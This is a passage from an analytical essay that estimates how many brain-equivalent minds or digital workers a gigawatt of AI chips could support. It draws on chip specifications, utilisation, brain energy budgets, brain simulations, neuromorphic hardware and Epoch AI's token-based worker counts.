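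Chips compute faster with shorter numbers because they can move only a limited number of bits per clock cycle, and the same wires and memory hold twice as many 8-bit numbers as 16-bit ones. The circuits that multiply shorter numbers are also smaller, so more of them fit on a chip. Halving the number of bits therefore roughly doubles peak speed. The H100, for example, goes from 989 trillion operations a second at 16 bits to 1,979 trillion at 8. The gain is sometimes larger. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) lists Nvidia's B300 at 4,500 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 14,000 trillion at 4, about three times as many.

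Manufacturers' figures often include another factor of two for "sparsity". If at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero, the chip can skip half the multiplications. Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* explains that training can hardly use this feature, and that a finished model needs an extra step called pruning to benefit from it. With sparsity, the H100's advertised peak is 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 3,958 trillion at 8. The 8-bit peak without sparsity is also 1,979 trillion, so it is easy to overstate the 16-bit speed by a factor of two. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses the 8-bit figure without sparsity to define an H100-equivalent.

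The counts below assume 16-bit arithmetic, but the brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s doesn't specify a precision. If 8 bits are enough, as Carlsmith guesses, the counts double, and a gigawatt of H100s could run about a million minds at peak instead of 500,000. Four bits may be slightly too few for a synapse, since one study found that a synapse's size holds at least 4.7 bits of information, but developers already get good results from some language models at 4 bits.

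### Why inference falls short of the peak

Pilz and colleagues assume that large training runs achieve 40% of peak FLOP/s. Epoch AI assumed a lower figure for inference, 5% to 30%, mainly because a chip producing text often spends much of its time waiting for data.

To produce one token, a language model multiplies each weight it uses by some value and adds the result to a running total. That is two operations per weight. The weights are in memory chips beside the processor, which has to read them again for each new token. At 8 bits a weight takes up one byte, so each byte read leads to two operations. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* gives the H100's memory bandwidth as 3.35 trillion bytes a second. In that second the chip could perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations, or about 590 for each byte. If it serves one user at a time, its utilisation is at most

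2 ÷ 590 = 0.3%

Operators get around this by serving many users together, which is called batching. The chip reads each weight once and uses it to compute every user's next token. In principle, a batch of about 300 users would keep the H100's arithmetic units fully busy.

Real batches fall short of this for several reasons. For each conversation, a model stores a record of the text so far, which the chip must read along with the weights for every new token. Users with different conversations cannot share these records. In long conversations, the records can take more memory than the weights, and an H100 has only 80 gigabytes for both. Large batches also make each user wait longer. But utilisation is much higher when a model reads a prompt than when it writes, because it can read many tokens at once. Agents that work for hours on a long record are hard to run efficiently, and Epoch AI expects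 shortages of computing power to affect such work most.

Over the long run, memory bandwidth has fallen further behind computing speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips rose by 69% a year from 2007 to 2025, while their memory bandwidth rose by 30%. Programs limited by memory bandwidth gain only from the slower increase. The latest generations look better. Each second, Nvidia's B200 can read 8 trillion bytes and do about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations (half its 4-bit figure), a ratio close to the H100's. Epoch AI's *AI chips* also reports that the world's capacity to run agents, a measure that accounts for memory and the links between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. FLOP/s therefore seem to have understated recent progress for agents.

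### The count per gigawatt

The same calculation works for newer hardware. The GB200 and GB300 are Nvidia systems that combine its B200 and B300 chips with ordinary processors, usually with 72 AI chips to a rack. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives server power per chip as 1,833 watts for the GB200 and 1,944 watts for the GB300. The ranges in the table come from the two PUE values. Dividing the FLOP/s per gigawatt by 10^15 gives the number of minds at peak.

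| Chip | 16-bit peak, FLOP/s | Rated power | Facility power per chip | Chips per gigawatt | FLOP/s per gigawatt | Minds at 30% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 0.99 × 10^15 | 700 W | 1.7–2.0 kW | 490,000–570,000 | 4.9–5.7 × 10^20 | 150,000–170,000 |
| GB200 (2024) | 2.5 × 10^15 | 1,200 W | 2.5–2.9 kW | 340,000–400,000 | 8.6–10 × 10^20 | 260,000–300,000 |
| GB300 (2025) | 2.25 × 10^15 | 1,100 W | 2.7–3.1 kW | 320,000–380,000 | 7.3–8.5 × 10^20 | 220,000–250,000 |

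At 5% utilisation, the counts fall to between about 24,000 and 50,000. With the older figure of 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a gigawatt of H100s would reach 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s and run 210,000 minds at 30% utilisation. Utilisation therefore affects the counts more than the choice of chip or the details of the building's power supply.

The GB300 appears to do worse than its predecessor partly because Del Sozzo and colleagues took the B300's speed and rated power from a different server design, so the table probably understates what the chip does in a GB300 rack. Nvidia also put much of the B300's improvement into 4-bit arithmetic. At that precision, a gigawatt of GB300s has a peak of 4.5 to 5.3 × 10^21 operations a second, about six times the 16-bit figure.

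Google's and Amazon's chips fall within the range of Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that a megawatt of computing equipment provides about 1,010 H100-equivalents with Google's recent chips and 750 with Amazon's Trainium2. Its figures for Nvidia work out to about 690 with the H100 and 1,210 with the GB200.

Epoch AI lists OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 1,018,696 H100-equivalents and 824 megawatts of power for computing equipment. With a PUE of 1.4, the whole site would need about 1.15 gigawatts. That makes 8.7 × 10^20 FLOP/s per gigawatt at 16 bits, enough for about 870,000 minds at peak or 260,000 at 30% utilisation, which agrees with the GB200 row of the table. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, built for Anthropic, has roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents on about 1.1 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI. It could run about 630,000 minds per gigawatt at peak, or 190,000 at 30%.

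The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI often calculates a site's computing capacity from its power and the chips' specifications, or its power from the number of chips. The power figures have some independent support. For Abilene, Epoch AI compared six sources, including company reports and estimates based on cooling equipment visible from above. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. If the highest figure were correct, the number of minds per gigawatt would be 23% lower.

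OpenAI's spending provides another check. OpenAI disclosed that it was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts into 1.74 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also gets an estimate of 1.64 million from the rental price of chips and the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing that year. The second estimate could be off by almost half in the upward direction, and the two are not fully independent. Epoch AI assumed that the 1.9 gigawatts covered only computing equipment, partly because assuming it covered whole buildings gave a surprisingly low number of chips. Still, a large error in FLOP/s per watt, such as a factor of five, would be hard to reconcile with what OpenAI pays.

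### Energy efficiency to 2030

Pilz and colleagues divided the peak 16-bit FLOP/s of leading AI supercomputers by the power their data centres need. The ratio rose 34% a year between 2019 and 2025 (90% confidence interval 25% to 43%). Nearly all of the gain came from new chips, since data centres were already losing little power to cooling and conversion. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found a similar rate for the chips alone. Del Sozzo and colleagues found a higher rate, 55% a year, for Nvidia's best chip of each year from 2007 to 2025.

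The higher rate includes gains that chipmakers cannot repeat. Nvidia's data-centre chips had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used their 32-bit speed for the earlier years. Their trend therefore includes the switch to 16 bits and the introduction in 2017 of tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Together these raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold.

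Recent chips suggest a lower rate. From the H100 in 2022 to the GB300 in 2025, peak 16-bit FLOP/s per watt of facility power rose about 1.5-fold, or 14% a year. This figure depends heavily on which two chips are compared. Ending with the GB200 instead gives 33% a year, close to the rate for supercomputers. The next table applies each rate for five years, starting from the GB300's peak of 800,000 minds per gigawatt.

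| Basis for the rate | Gain per year | Gain by 2030 | Minds per gigawatt at peak | At 30% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 to GB300 | 14% | 1.9× | 1.6 million | 470,000 |
| Pilz and colleagues | 34% | 4.3× | 3.5 million | 1.0 million |
| Epoch AI | 40% | 5.4× | 4.3 million | 1.3 million |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 55% | 9.1× | 7.3 million | 2.2 million |

Pilz and colleagues also forecast that, on current trends, the largest AI supercomputer of June 2030 would perform 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s on 9 gigawatts. That is 2.2 million minds per gigawatt at peak, fewer than their efficiency trend gives in the table. They extrapolated from xAI's Colossus, which is filled with H100s and the similar H200s. They assumed that computing would grow 2.5-fold a year and power 2-fold, which implies an efficiency gain of only 25% a year.

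Counting each chip at its lowest precision makes progress look much faster. The H100 at 8 bits and the GB300 at 4 bits differ more than fourfold in operations per watt, a gain of about 67% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that this can continue, and there is little room to reduce precision below 4 bits. Anyone forecasting from headline figures would be assuming that lower precision, the main source of improvement in the last few years, can keep providing gains, and that a 4-bit operation is as useful to a mind as a 16-bit one. The 34% rate seems the most reasonable of those in the table, because it covers whole data centres at a fixed precision. It applies only to new sites, so a company's average will lag while it keeps older chips running.

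### What the specifications leave out

Peak FLOP/s depends on which kind of arithmetic the designers chose to make fast. Pilz and colleagues compare two supercomputers, Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku. On a standard test of solving a large set of equations, the two machines perform almost equally well, at 5.6 × 10^17 and 4.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. But Eagle's 8-bit peak is nearly seven times Fugaku's, because Fugaku has no chips designed for low-precision arithmetic. Counting minds by 8-bit FLOP/s would therefore give Eagle nearly seven times as many as Fugaku.

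A chip's specification also doesn't show how much useful work a program gets from each operation. Better software can produce the same answer with fewer FLOP, which raises the output of a data centre without changing its FLOP/s. Any estimate of useful work therefore has to assume a particular program. For instance, Epoch AI assumed in its study of future shortages that the chips were serving one model, Kimi K2.6.

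Memory may be a tighter limit than arithmetic. A gigawatt of H100s has about 40,000 terabytes of memory. If every mind needed its own 3 to 600 terabytes of synaptic weights, there would be room for 67 to 13,000 minds, instead of the 500,000 that arithmetic alone would allow. Replacing the H100s with GB300s would slightly more than double these numbers.

Bandwidth would allow more minds than storage, but fewer than the 500,000 per gigawatt estimated from FLOP/s. At the lower of the earlier estimates, 10 to 1,000 terabytes a second, each mind would need 3 to 300 H100s, so a gigawatt could run 1,700 to 170,000 minds. Storage and bandwidth are both less limiting for minds that share one set of weights, so 500,000 is more plausible for copies of one mind than for different minds.

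## Energy used by the brain and by simulations of it

The brain's power use is much easier to measure than its computation. Burning food with a litre of oxygen releases about 20 kilojoules, so physiologists can convert the brain's oxygen use into watts. *Synapses*, a paper on the brain's energy demands, puts that oxygen use at 49 millilitres a minute for an adult at rest, or about 16 watts. Puiu (2025), in ZME Science, gives 17 watts, and Hypertextbook's *Power of a Human Brain* includes an estimate of 23 watts, a fifth of the energy from a diet of 2,400 calories a day. At the usual round figure of 20 watts, a gigawatt equals the power used by 50 million brains.

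### What the 20-watt figure shows

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so the laws of physics can't require more than that for human-level thought. But this doesn't show that chips can do the same. If a mind needs 10^15 FLOP/s, running it on 20 watts would take a computer that performs 5 × 10^13 operations per joule. A gigawatt of H100s performs about 5 × 10^11 per joule at peak, a hundredth of that. If Carlsmith's lowest mechanistic figure of 10^13 FLOP/s were enough, the same chips at peak would already match the brain's energy efficiency, and if a mind needed 10^17, they would fall short by a factor of 10,000.

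Thought may be possible on less than the 20 watts the brain uses. Evolution could only produce a brain made of living cells, which grow, repair themselves and take their fuel from the blood. Engineers don't face those constraints, though how far physics would allow them to improve on the brain is disputed.

The brain's 20 watts also leaves out the energy the rest of the body uses to support it. The heart and lungs deliver oxygen, the gut supplies fuel, and the blood carries away heat. A data centre's facility power includes the equivalents of these services, so the 20-watt figure is more comparable to the power used by the chips alone.

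Powell's shortcut converts a data centre's power into a number of brains by dividing it by 20 watts. This compares only energy use, so a 50-megawatt aluminium smelter would also equal 2.5 million brains. If new chips did twice as much work per joule, the number of brains per megawatt would stay the same. Powell presents the rule as a follow-up to his argument that AI's recent results in mathematics come from "condensed energy and channeled brute force" rather than intelligence. The rule can't show whether he is right, because it doesn't include how much energy the mathematics took or how much a mathematician would have used.

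Even among brains, equal power does not mean equal ability. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* estimates the energy use of different animals' brains from their number of neurons. Its figures imply about 4 watts for an orangutan's cortex and 12 for a human's. The cortices of three orangutans therefore use about as much power as one person's, but three orangutans can't do a person's job.

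### How the brain spends its power

Hard thinking raises the brain's energy use by only about 5%, according to Puiu. The brain uses most of its energy whether or not a person is concentrating, so there is no simple way to say how many joules a thought uses.

*Brain power* (Balasubramanian, 2021) cites an estimate that neural signals and their effects on receiving cells use 80% of the brain's ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel. The paper also distinguishes communication from computation. Communication moves information from place to place without changing it, as the optic nerve does between the eye and the brain. Computation turns inputs into a different output, for example when a neuron combines thousands of signals and fires.

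In *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, Levy and Calvert (2021) used this distinction to divide the cortex's energy budget. They treated each neuron as estimating a hidden quantity from its inputs and encoding the result in the time between its spikes. They calculated that computation in the cortex uses 0.1 watts of ATP, while long-distance communication uses 3.5 watts.

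The ratio of communication energy to computation energy depends on how energy use is divided between the two. An earlier version of the paper, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020), put computation at 0.2 watts and the ratio at just over 20. A different definition of computation could change the ratio further. In both versions, communication uses far more energy than computation.

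The 0.1 watts covers only computation, and neurons must also communicate to produce thought, so dividing a gigawatt by 0.1 watts does not show that it could run 10 billion minds. The 0.1 watts also covers only the cortex, and it is energy in ATP, whereas the 20 watts is energy in glucose, some of which the body loses as heat while making ATP.

Chips also use more energy to move data than to compute with it. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites figures of about 20 femtojoules (20 × 10^-15 joules) for adding two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules for fetching them from memory, roughly 64,000 times as much. At 20 femtojoules each, 10^15 additions a second would take 20 watts, the same as a brain. If the chip had to fetch new numbers for every addition, the power would rise to 1.3 megawatts:

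10^15 additions per second × 20 × 10^-15 joules = 20 watts

10^15 fetches per second × 1.3 × 10^-9 joules = 1.3 million watts

Real AI chips fall between these extremes because they use each number many times after fetching it. An H100 at peak uses about 2 × 10^-12 joules of facility energy per operation, or 2 kilowatts for 10^15 FLOP/s. The comparison slightly favors chips, since multiplying takes more energy than adding. But it suggests that, if 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for a mind, most of the energy gap between chips and brains comes from things other than arithmetic, especially moving data.

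### The energy cost of a human worker

A brain can't work without a body, and a body needs food, housing and transport. For someone comparing AI systems with workers, the energy used to provide these may matter more than the brain's 20 watts.

A diet of 2,400 calories a day supplies 116 watts, so a gigawatt equals the food energy of about 8.6 million people. Each person's share of the world's energy use is much larger. The world uses roughly 600 exajoules (6 × 10^20 joules) of primary energy a year, which is the energy in fuels and other sources before conversion losses. That averages 19 terawatts, or about 2.3 kilowatts for each of some 8 billion people, and the figure per person is several times higher in some rich countries.

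The last column of the table multiplies each human figure by 4.2, to compare people with machines that work round the clock.

| What the figure includes | Watts per person | People per gigawatt | Watts per round-the-clock worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 20 | 50 million | 84 |
| Whole body | 116 | 8.6 million | 490 |
| Share of the world's energy use | 2,300 | 430,000 | 9,700 |

If a mind requires 10^15 FLOP/s, running one on H100s at 30% utilisation takes 6 to 7 kilowatts. That is about 300 times the power of a brain, but less than the 9.7 kilowatts in the last row of the table, which uses the widest definition of a worker's energy use. By that definition, current chips might already be competitive with people.

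Replacing a worker with a machine would not save the full 2.3 kilowatts, because people heat their homes and travel whether or not they have a job. The 6 to 7 kilowatts excludes the energy needed to make the chips and train the model, whereas a person's share of the economy's energy use includes some of what factories and schools use.

### Simulations of neural tissue

Brain simulations offer another way to estimate the power needed per mind. Researchers have simulated large numbers of neurons on computers, and the power used can be extrapolated to a simulation that matches the size and speed of a human brain.

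In 2013 a Japanese and German team ran one of the largest brain simulations on the K computer, then Japan's leading supercomputer. The simulated network had 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses, according to RIKEN (2013), the Japanese research institute that announced the result. Simulating one second of activity took 40 minutes on 82,944 processors. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) lists a slightly larger run on K, with 1.86 billion neurons and 11.1 trillion synapses, which took 2,482 seconds per simulated second.

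Speeds like these depend on how often the simulated neurons fire. *Digital Twin Brain* also lists a network of 1.6 billion neurons that ran about 643 times slower than real time for each spike per second in its neurons' average firing rate. If its running time stayed proportional to the firing rate, that network would run about 3,200 times slower than real time at five spikes a second and about 100 times slower at Lennie's 0.16.

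In 2025, a team from Japan and the United States simulated a whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, K's successor. The model was much smaller than the one run on K but far more detailed. It had almost 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions, according to the Japanese university of one of the project's leaders (UEC 2025). Each neuron was divided into hundreds of compartments, so the model could follow activity inside the cell. GeekWire reports that simulating one second of brain activity took no more than 32 seconds.

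Neither RIKEN nor UEC gives the power of these runs in its announcement, so scaling them requires an assumption. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, put the American supercomputer Frontier at 21 megawatts. Taking 20 megawatts for K and Fugaku as well, the calculation for K is:

20 megawatts × 2,400 seconds = 4.8 × 10^10 joules per simulated second

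4.8 × 10^10 joules × (10^11 ÷ 1.73 × 10^9 neurons) = 2.8 × 10^12 joules per simulated second

Simulating a human brain this way in real time would therefore take 2.8 terawatts, so a gigawatt would run about 0.0004 of a brain. The table gives the same calculation for Fugaku, assuming it simulated 9 million neurons.

| Machine | Type of neuron | Energy per simulated second | Power for 10^11 neurons in real time | Minds per gigawatt |
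|---|---|---|---|---|
| K (2013) | Simple | 4.8 × 10^10 J | 2.8 terawatts | 0.0004 |
| Fugaku (2025) | Detailed | 6.4 × 10^8 J | 7.1 terawatts | 0.0001 |

Doubling or halving the assumed power would make little difference to such small numbers. The other assumptions matter more. The calculation treats energy as proportional to the number of neurons, although the mouse model has about 2,900 synapses per neuron and human neurons may have up to 10,000. It also assumes that adding machines can speed up the simulation thousands of times without waste. Finally, it counts a brain-sized simulation as a mind, although neither of these networks could do anything a person does.

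### Why the simulations use so much energy

Both results are worse than the biological detail alone would make them, because brain simulations use supercomputers very inefficiently. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the mouse model ran at 7.31 × 10^15 FLOP/s, less than 2% of the more than 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s that Fugaku can reach.

These figures also give an estimate of the arithmetic required, separate from the machine that performs it. The run performed about 2.3 × 10^17 operations over 32 seconds, or 2.6 × 10^10 per neuron per simulated second. For 10^11 neurons, this comes to 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Beniaguev and his co-authors trained a deep network to imitate a detailed model of one neuron, and an estimate based on that network gives a similar total of 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, though the methods differ enough that the match may be a coincidence.

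A gigawatt of H100s has a peak of 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s, so it could supply a fifth of that total. No one has shown that the program could keep those chips fully busy at 16-bit precision, but if it could, a detailed simulation of a human brain would need about 5 gigawatts instead of 7,100. This suggests that most of the 7,100 gigawatts is due to older processors and poor utilisation, and that even with perfect utilisation, a detailed simulation would need far more power than a single data centre has.

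In *CerebroSim*, Feng and colleagues describe a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain, and 100 trillion synapses. They ran it at 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. That is 1.1% of the nodes' combined peak of about 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s at 64-bit precision.

Much of the difficulty is communication, as it is in the brain. Neurons send many tiny signals to scattered destinations, and the messages between processors averaged 357 bytes. Network links work best with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes, and 357-byte messages would use about 4% of a link's capacity. Feng and colleagues therefore combined messages that were going the same way. They also sent data while the processors did other work, which was possible because a spike takes time to reach its target. These changes made the program 59% to 262% faster than a version using standard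 communication software.

Memory was another constraint. The whole model needed at least 4,608 nodes, which together hold about 2,650 terabytes, more than four times the upper estimate of 600 terabytes for the brain's synaptic weights. In test simulations of a small part of the brain, Feng and colleagues cut memory use to 21.8% of the original by regenerating synapses from random numbers when needed. This works because the model's connections are random and never change. It can't regenerate the synapses of a mind that has learned something, because their strengths depend on experience.

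Feng and colleagues do not report how much power their run used or how much biological time it covered, so the run can't be scaled like the others. Its core took at least 2,900 seconds and about 7 × 10^19 operations. Running the model in real time would take 7 × 10^19 FLOP/s if those operations produced one second of brain activity, or 7 × 10^17 FLOP/s if they produced 100 seconds. Both figures are above Carlsmith's mechanistic range, even though the model has simple neurons and no synaptic learning.

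The Digital Brain, an earlier model on the same scale, had fewer connections. Feng and colleagues describe it as having 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics chips, or about 560 synapses per neuron. A model called "human-scale" may therefore match the brain only in its number of neurons. The project's paper, *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), reports tests of how the number of synapses affects efficiency in smaller networks, which had 1.5 billion neurons and 100 to 1,000 synapses per neuron. It estimates that the average number of synapses per neuron could reach 5,000 if researchers accepted low efficiency.

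These simulations have other uses. Feng and colleagues compared firing patterns in healthy and epileptic versions of their model, and they hope researchers will use it to test treatments. Such work requires a model to reproduce what brain tissue does, but not to be intelligent.

### Neuromorphic machines

Neuromorphic computers have circuits that imitate neurons and synapses. They store connection strengths beside the circuits that use them, and they compute mostly when a spike arrives. In principle, this saves much of the energy that ordinary chips spend on fetching data and updating inactive synapses.

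Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, is one of the largest neuromorphic computers. Intel says it supports up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses and draws at most 2,600 watts. Matching the number of neurons in a human brain would take 87 of these machines and about 230 kilowatts, which gives around 4,400 brains per gigawatt. But Hala Point has only about 110 synapses per neuron. Matching the human brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would take 780 to 7,800 machines and 2 to 20 megawatts, which gives about 50 to 500 brains per gigawatt.

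The count could be higher if the machines ran faster than a brain. Intel claims that Hala Point can run its full number of neurons at 20 times the speed of a human brain. If that were also true with every synapse in use, a gigawatt could run the equivalent of 1,000 to 10,000 brains at human speed. These figures are based on specifications, though, and nobody has run a human-scale network on such machines.

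The maximum power draw of a single machine may also be a poor guide to the power draw of thousands. *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems* points out that estimates based on computation alone leave out the energy used to send spikes, read memory and run supporting equipment. Actual power also depends on what the network is doing. *Benchmarking Neuromorphic Hardware and Its Energy Expenditure* describes how to separate the power an idle machine draws from the energy used to simulate neurons, produce and transmit spikes, and change synapses. If most of the power goes on keeping the machine switched on, a network that rarely fires will save less energy than expected from the design.

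Even so, Hala Point's specifications imply at least 100,000 times as many brains per gigawatt as the K and Fugaku runs. The specifications imply far fewer than the 150,000 or more per gigawatt estimated from the FLOP/s of H100s, mainly because Hala Point has to store every synapse separately. If each mind on H100s also needs its own synaptic weights, memory limits the count to between 67 and 13,000 per gigawatt, which overlaps with Hala Point's range.

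### Whether a machine has to reproduce the biology

Stiefel and Coggan argue that superintelligent AI would need far more power than any country can generate. They claim that intelligence results from a very large number of computations and that a machine can match human intelligence only by performing equally complex computations at the same rate. They base their estimate of the power required on the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in detail.

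The simulation they use had 10 million neurons and drew 270 kilowatts. It took more than eight hours to produce one second of activity. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, which raises the power to 2.7 gigawatts at the same slow speed. Running it in real time means using eight hours' worth of energy every second:

2.7 gigawatts × 28,800 = 78 terawatts

At that rate, one mind would use about four times as much energy as all of humanity does. Stiefel and Coggan's own figure is higher. They conclude that the brain, which they say uses 12 watts, is 2.7 × 10^13 times as efficient as the computers, but their inputs give a ratio of about 6.5 × 10^12, a quarter as large. They also multiply by three for a machine that is as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees. In their main estimate, they multiply by another 8 billion so that the machine could outdo humanity as a whole.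 Neither factor applies to a human-equivalent mind.

The Fugaku run suggests that such estimates can change quickly. Blue Brain's simulation used about 780 joules per neuron for each simulated second, while the later mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku used about 70, if the machine drew 20 megawatts. Using the Fugaku figure would lower the estimate of 78 terawatts to 7. The models differ, so better hardware and software may not explain the whole drop.

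A more basic objection is that an AI does not have to copy the brain's biology to match its abilities. Stiefel and Coggan accept this but reply that it would still have to do the same amount of computation. In their view, networks of highly simplified neurons "will certainly not suffice", because real neurons also process information through their branching shapes, proteins and genes. Even if leaving out the exact biology made a machine 1,000 times more efficient, they argue, it would need 78 gigawatts instead of 78 terawatts, still far too much for their purposes.

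The reply assumes that the energy needed to simulate a neuron measures how much useful computation the neuron does. It compares intelligence to pulling a cart, which takes the same work whether an ox or a car does it. But applying that comparison fairly would require measuring the work done on the cart. A detailed brain simulation is more like calculating the chemistry of the ox's muscles. That calculation could take any amount of energy, and the amount wouldn't show how much a car needs to pull the cart.

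The method gives absurd results for computers, as does counting a V100's transistors. A program that calculates the voltages and currents in every transistor of a chip runs far more slowly than the chip itself, so by Stiefel and Coggan's reasoning the chip is vastly more efficient than a computer made of identical chips.

Simulating one mouse neuron on Fugaku took about 2.6 × 10^10 FLOP per simulated second. EfficientNet-B2, the image-classification network that Carlsmith used, needs 10^10 FLOP/s to classify ten pictures a second. A program can therefore recognise objects with less arithmetic than a detailed simulation of one neuron requires, although people need millions of neurons for the same task.

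Stiefel and Coggan would not accept this example, because they don't count success in limited domains as evidence of human-like intelligence. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* similarly calls language models remarkable tools but arguably not intelligent by any useful definition. Recognising pictures and writing programs are only part of what a person can do, but Stiefel and Coggan's estimate holds only if the remaining abilities need billions of times more power than the ones machines already have. The only evidence they give for this is the complexity of cells.

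Their case is stronger if the machine is meant to copy a particular person's brain, or if a mind depends on the brain's own physical processes. Leaving out biological detail might then change the result in important ways, and nobody knows how much detail would be enough. With neurons as detailed as those in the mouse simulation, one copy would need about 5 gigawatts, even on fully used H100s.

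## Counts from tokens, task times and training clusters

Work-equivalent counts compare the output of AI systems with that of people, so they need no figure for the brain. The best-documented example is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI of October 2025, by Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*

### From chips to tokens

Epoch AI estimated from press reports that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 800,000 to 1.4 million. About 44% of them, or 480,000, were running models rather than training them. Epoch AI assumed 4-bit arithmetic on chips that support it, 8-bit on the rest, and utilisation of 5% to 30%, which gave about 10^25 FLOP a day. The peak for 480,000 H100s at 8 bits is about 8 × 10^25 FLOP a day, so the estimate implies roughly 12% utilisation.

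The next step is the computation per token. Many models use only some of their weights for each token, and Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 uses 50 billion to 300 billion. At two operations per weight, a token takes 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP:

10^25 FLOP per day ÷ (1 to 6 × 10^11 FLOP per token) = 17 to 100 trillion tokens per day

Epoch AI also estimated the number from usage. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, almost six times as many as a year earlier, so by September it was probably handling about 4 billion. If the average message involved 4,000 tokens, and software using OpenAI's models directly added another quarter, the total would be 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion. Epoch AI took its figure to be about right because Google's models processed 980 trillion tokens a month in July 2025, or more than 30 trillion a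 day. This is a loose check, because "processed" may include the tokens that models read as well as those they write.

### From tokens to workers

Epoch AI tried two ways of converting a model's tokens into human working time. The first uses the speed of human thought, which it put at 380 words a minute. That is about 8.4 tokens a second, or 240,000 in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.

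This assumes that a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought. The second rate instead uses results from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems on tasks, mostly in software, that it has also timed people doing. On a task that takes a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens. Eight hours of such work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens a day match the work of 2.4 million to 24 million people.

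Epoch AI combined the two rates into a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The median corresponds to about 2.7 million tokens per worker per working day. The task-based rate has nearly the same midpoint, so the thinking-speed rate seems to have affected the width of the interval more than the median.

To get workers per gigawatt, one also needs the power of the chips. At 2 kilowatts of facility power each, 480,000 H100s draw 0.96 gigawatts:

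7 million workers ÷ 0.96 gigawatts = 7.3 million workers per gigawatt

The 90% interval becomes about 420,000 to 310 million. OpenAI also had newer chips, which need less power for the same computation. Its disclosed power use at the end of 2025 implies about 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, which would raise the central figure to 9.5 million. Each of these workers works eight hours a day, so at 2 kilowatts per chip, a gigawatt runs about 2.4 million of them at any moment, using about 410 watts each.

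### The gap between tokens and brains

Epoch AI compared its result with a brain-equivalent count. It divided the same 10^25 FLOP a day by 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, got about 100,000 workers, and described this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate. The division gives

10^25 FLOP ÷ 86,400 seconds ÷ 10^15 FLOP/s = 116,000

and 7 million is only about 60 times as many. The 500 may come from an earlier version of the calculation. The summary by Denain and colleagues speaks of "tens of millions" of digital workers, and 500 times 100,000 is 50 million. Allowing for the digital workers' eight-hour shifts reduces the gap to a factor of 20.

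The rest comes from GPT-5 needing little computation to keep pace with a person. The table multiplies each exchange rate by 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP per token.

| Exchange rate | Tokens per second | FLOP/s needed |
|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed | 8.4 | 0.8–5 × 10^12 |
| GPT-5 on METR's tasks | 28–280 | 3 × 10^12 to 1.7 × 10^14 |

Writing at the speed of human thought therefore takes GPT-5 about 200 to 1,200 times less computation than the 10^15 FLOP/s usually assumed for a brain. At 10^15 FLOP/s, it could write 1,700 to 10,000 tokens a second. The task-based rate has a midpoint of about 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, 46 times less than 10^15. The final counts differ by a factor of 20 rather than 46 because Epoch AI's figure of 19 trillion tokens a day is about half what the chips would produce at the midpoint of Epoch AI's assumptions.

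A figure of 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s is near the bottom of Carlsmith's mechanistic range for the brain, so the two methods could agree if the brain needs as little computation as his lowest estimates. But GPT-5's efficiency is poor evidence that it does. A pocket calculator uses a tiny fraction of 10^13 FLOP/s to multiply faster than an accountant, but that is no basis for estimating how much the accountant's brain computes. GPT-5 can do far more of an accountant's work than a calculator can, but its efficiency is still no basis for estimating the computation needed for the work it can't yet do.

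### Estimates from prices and chips

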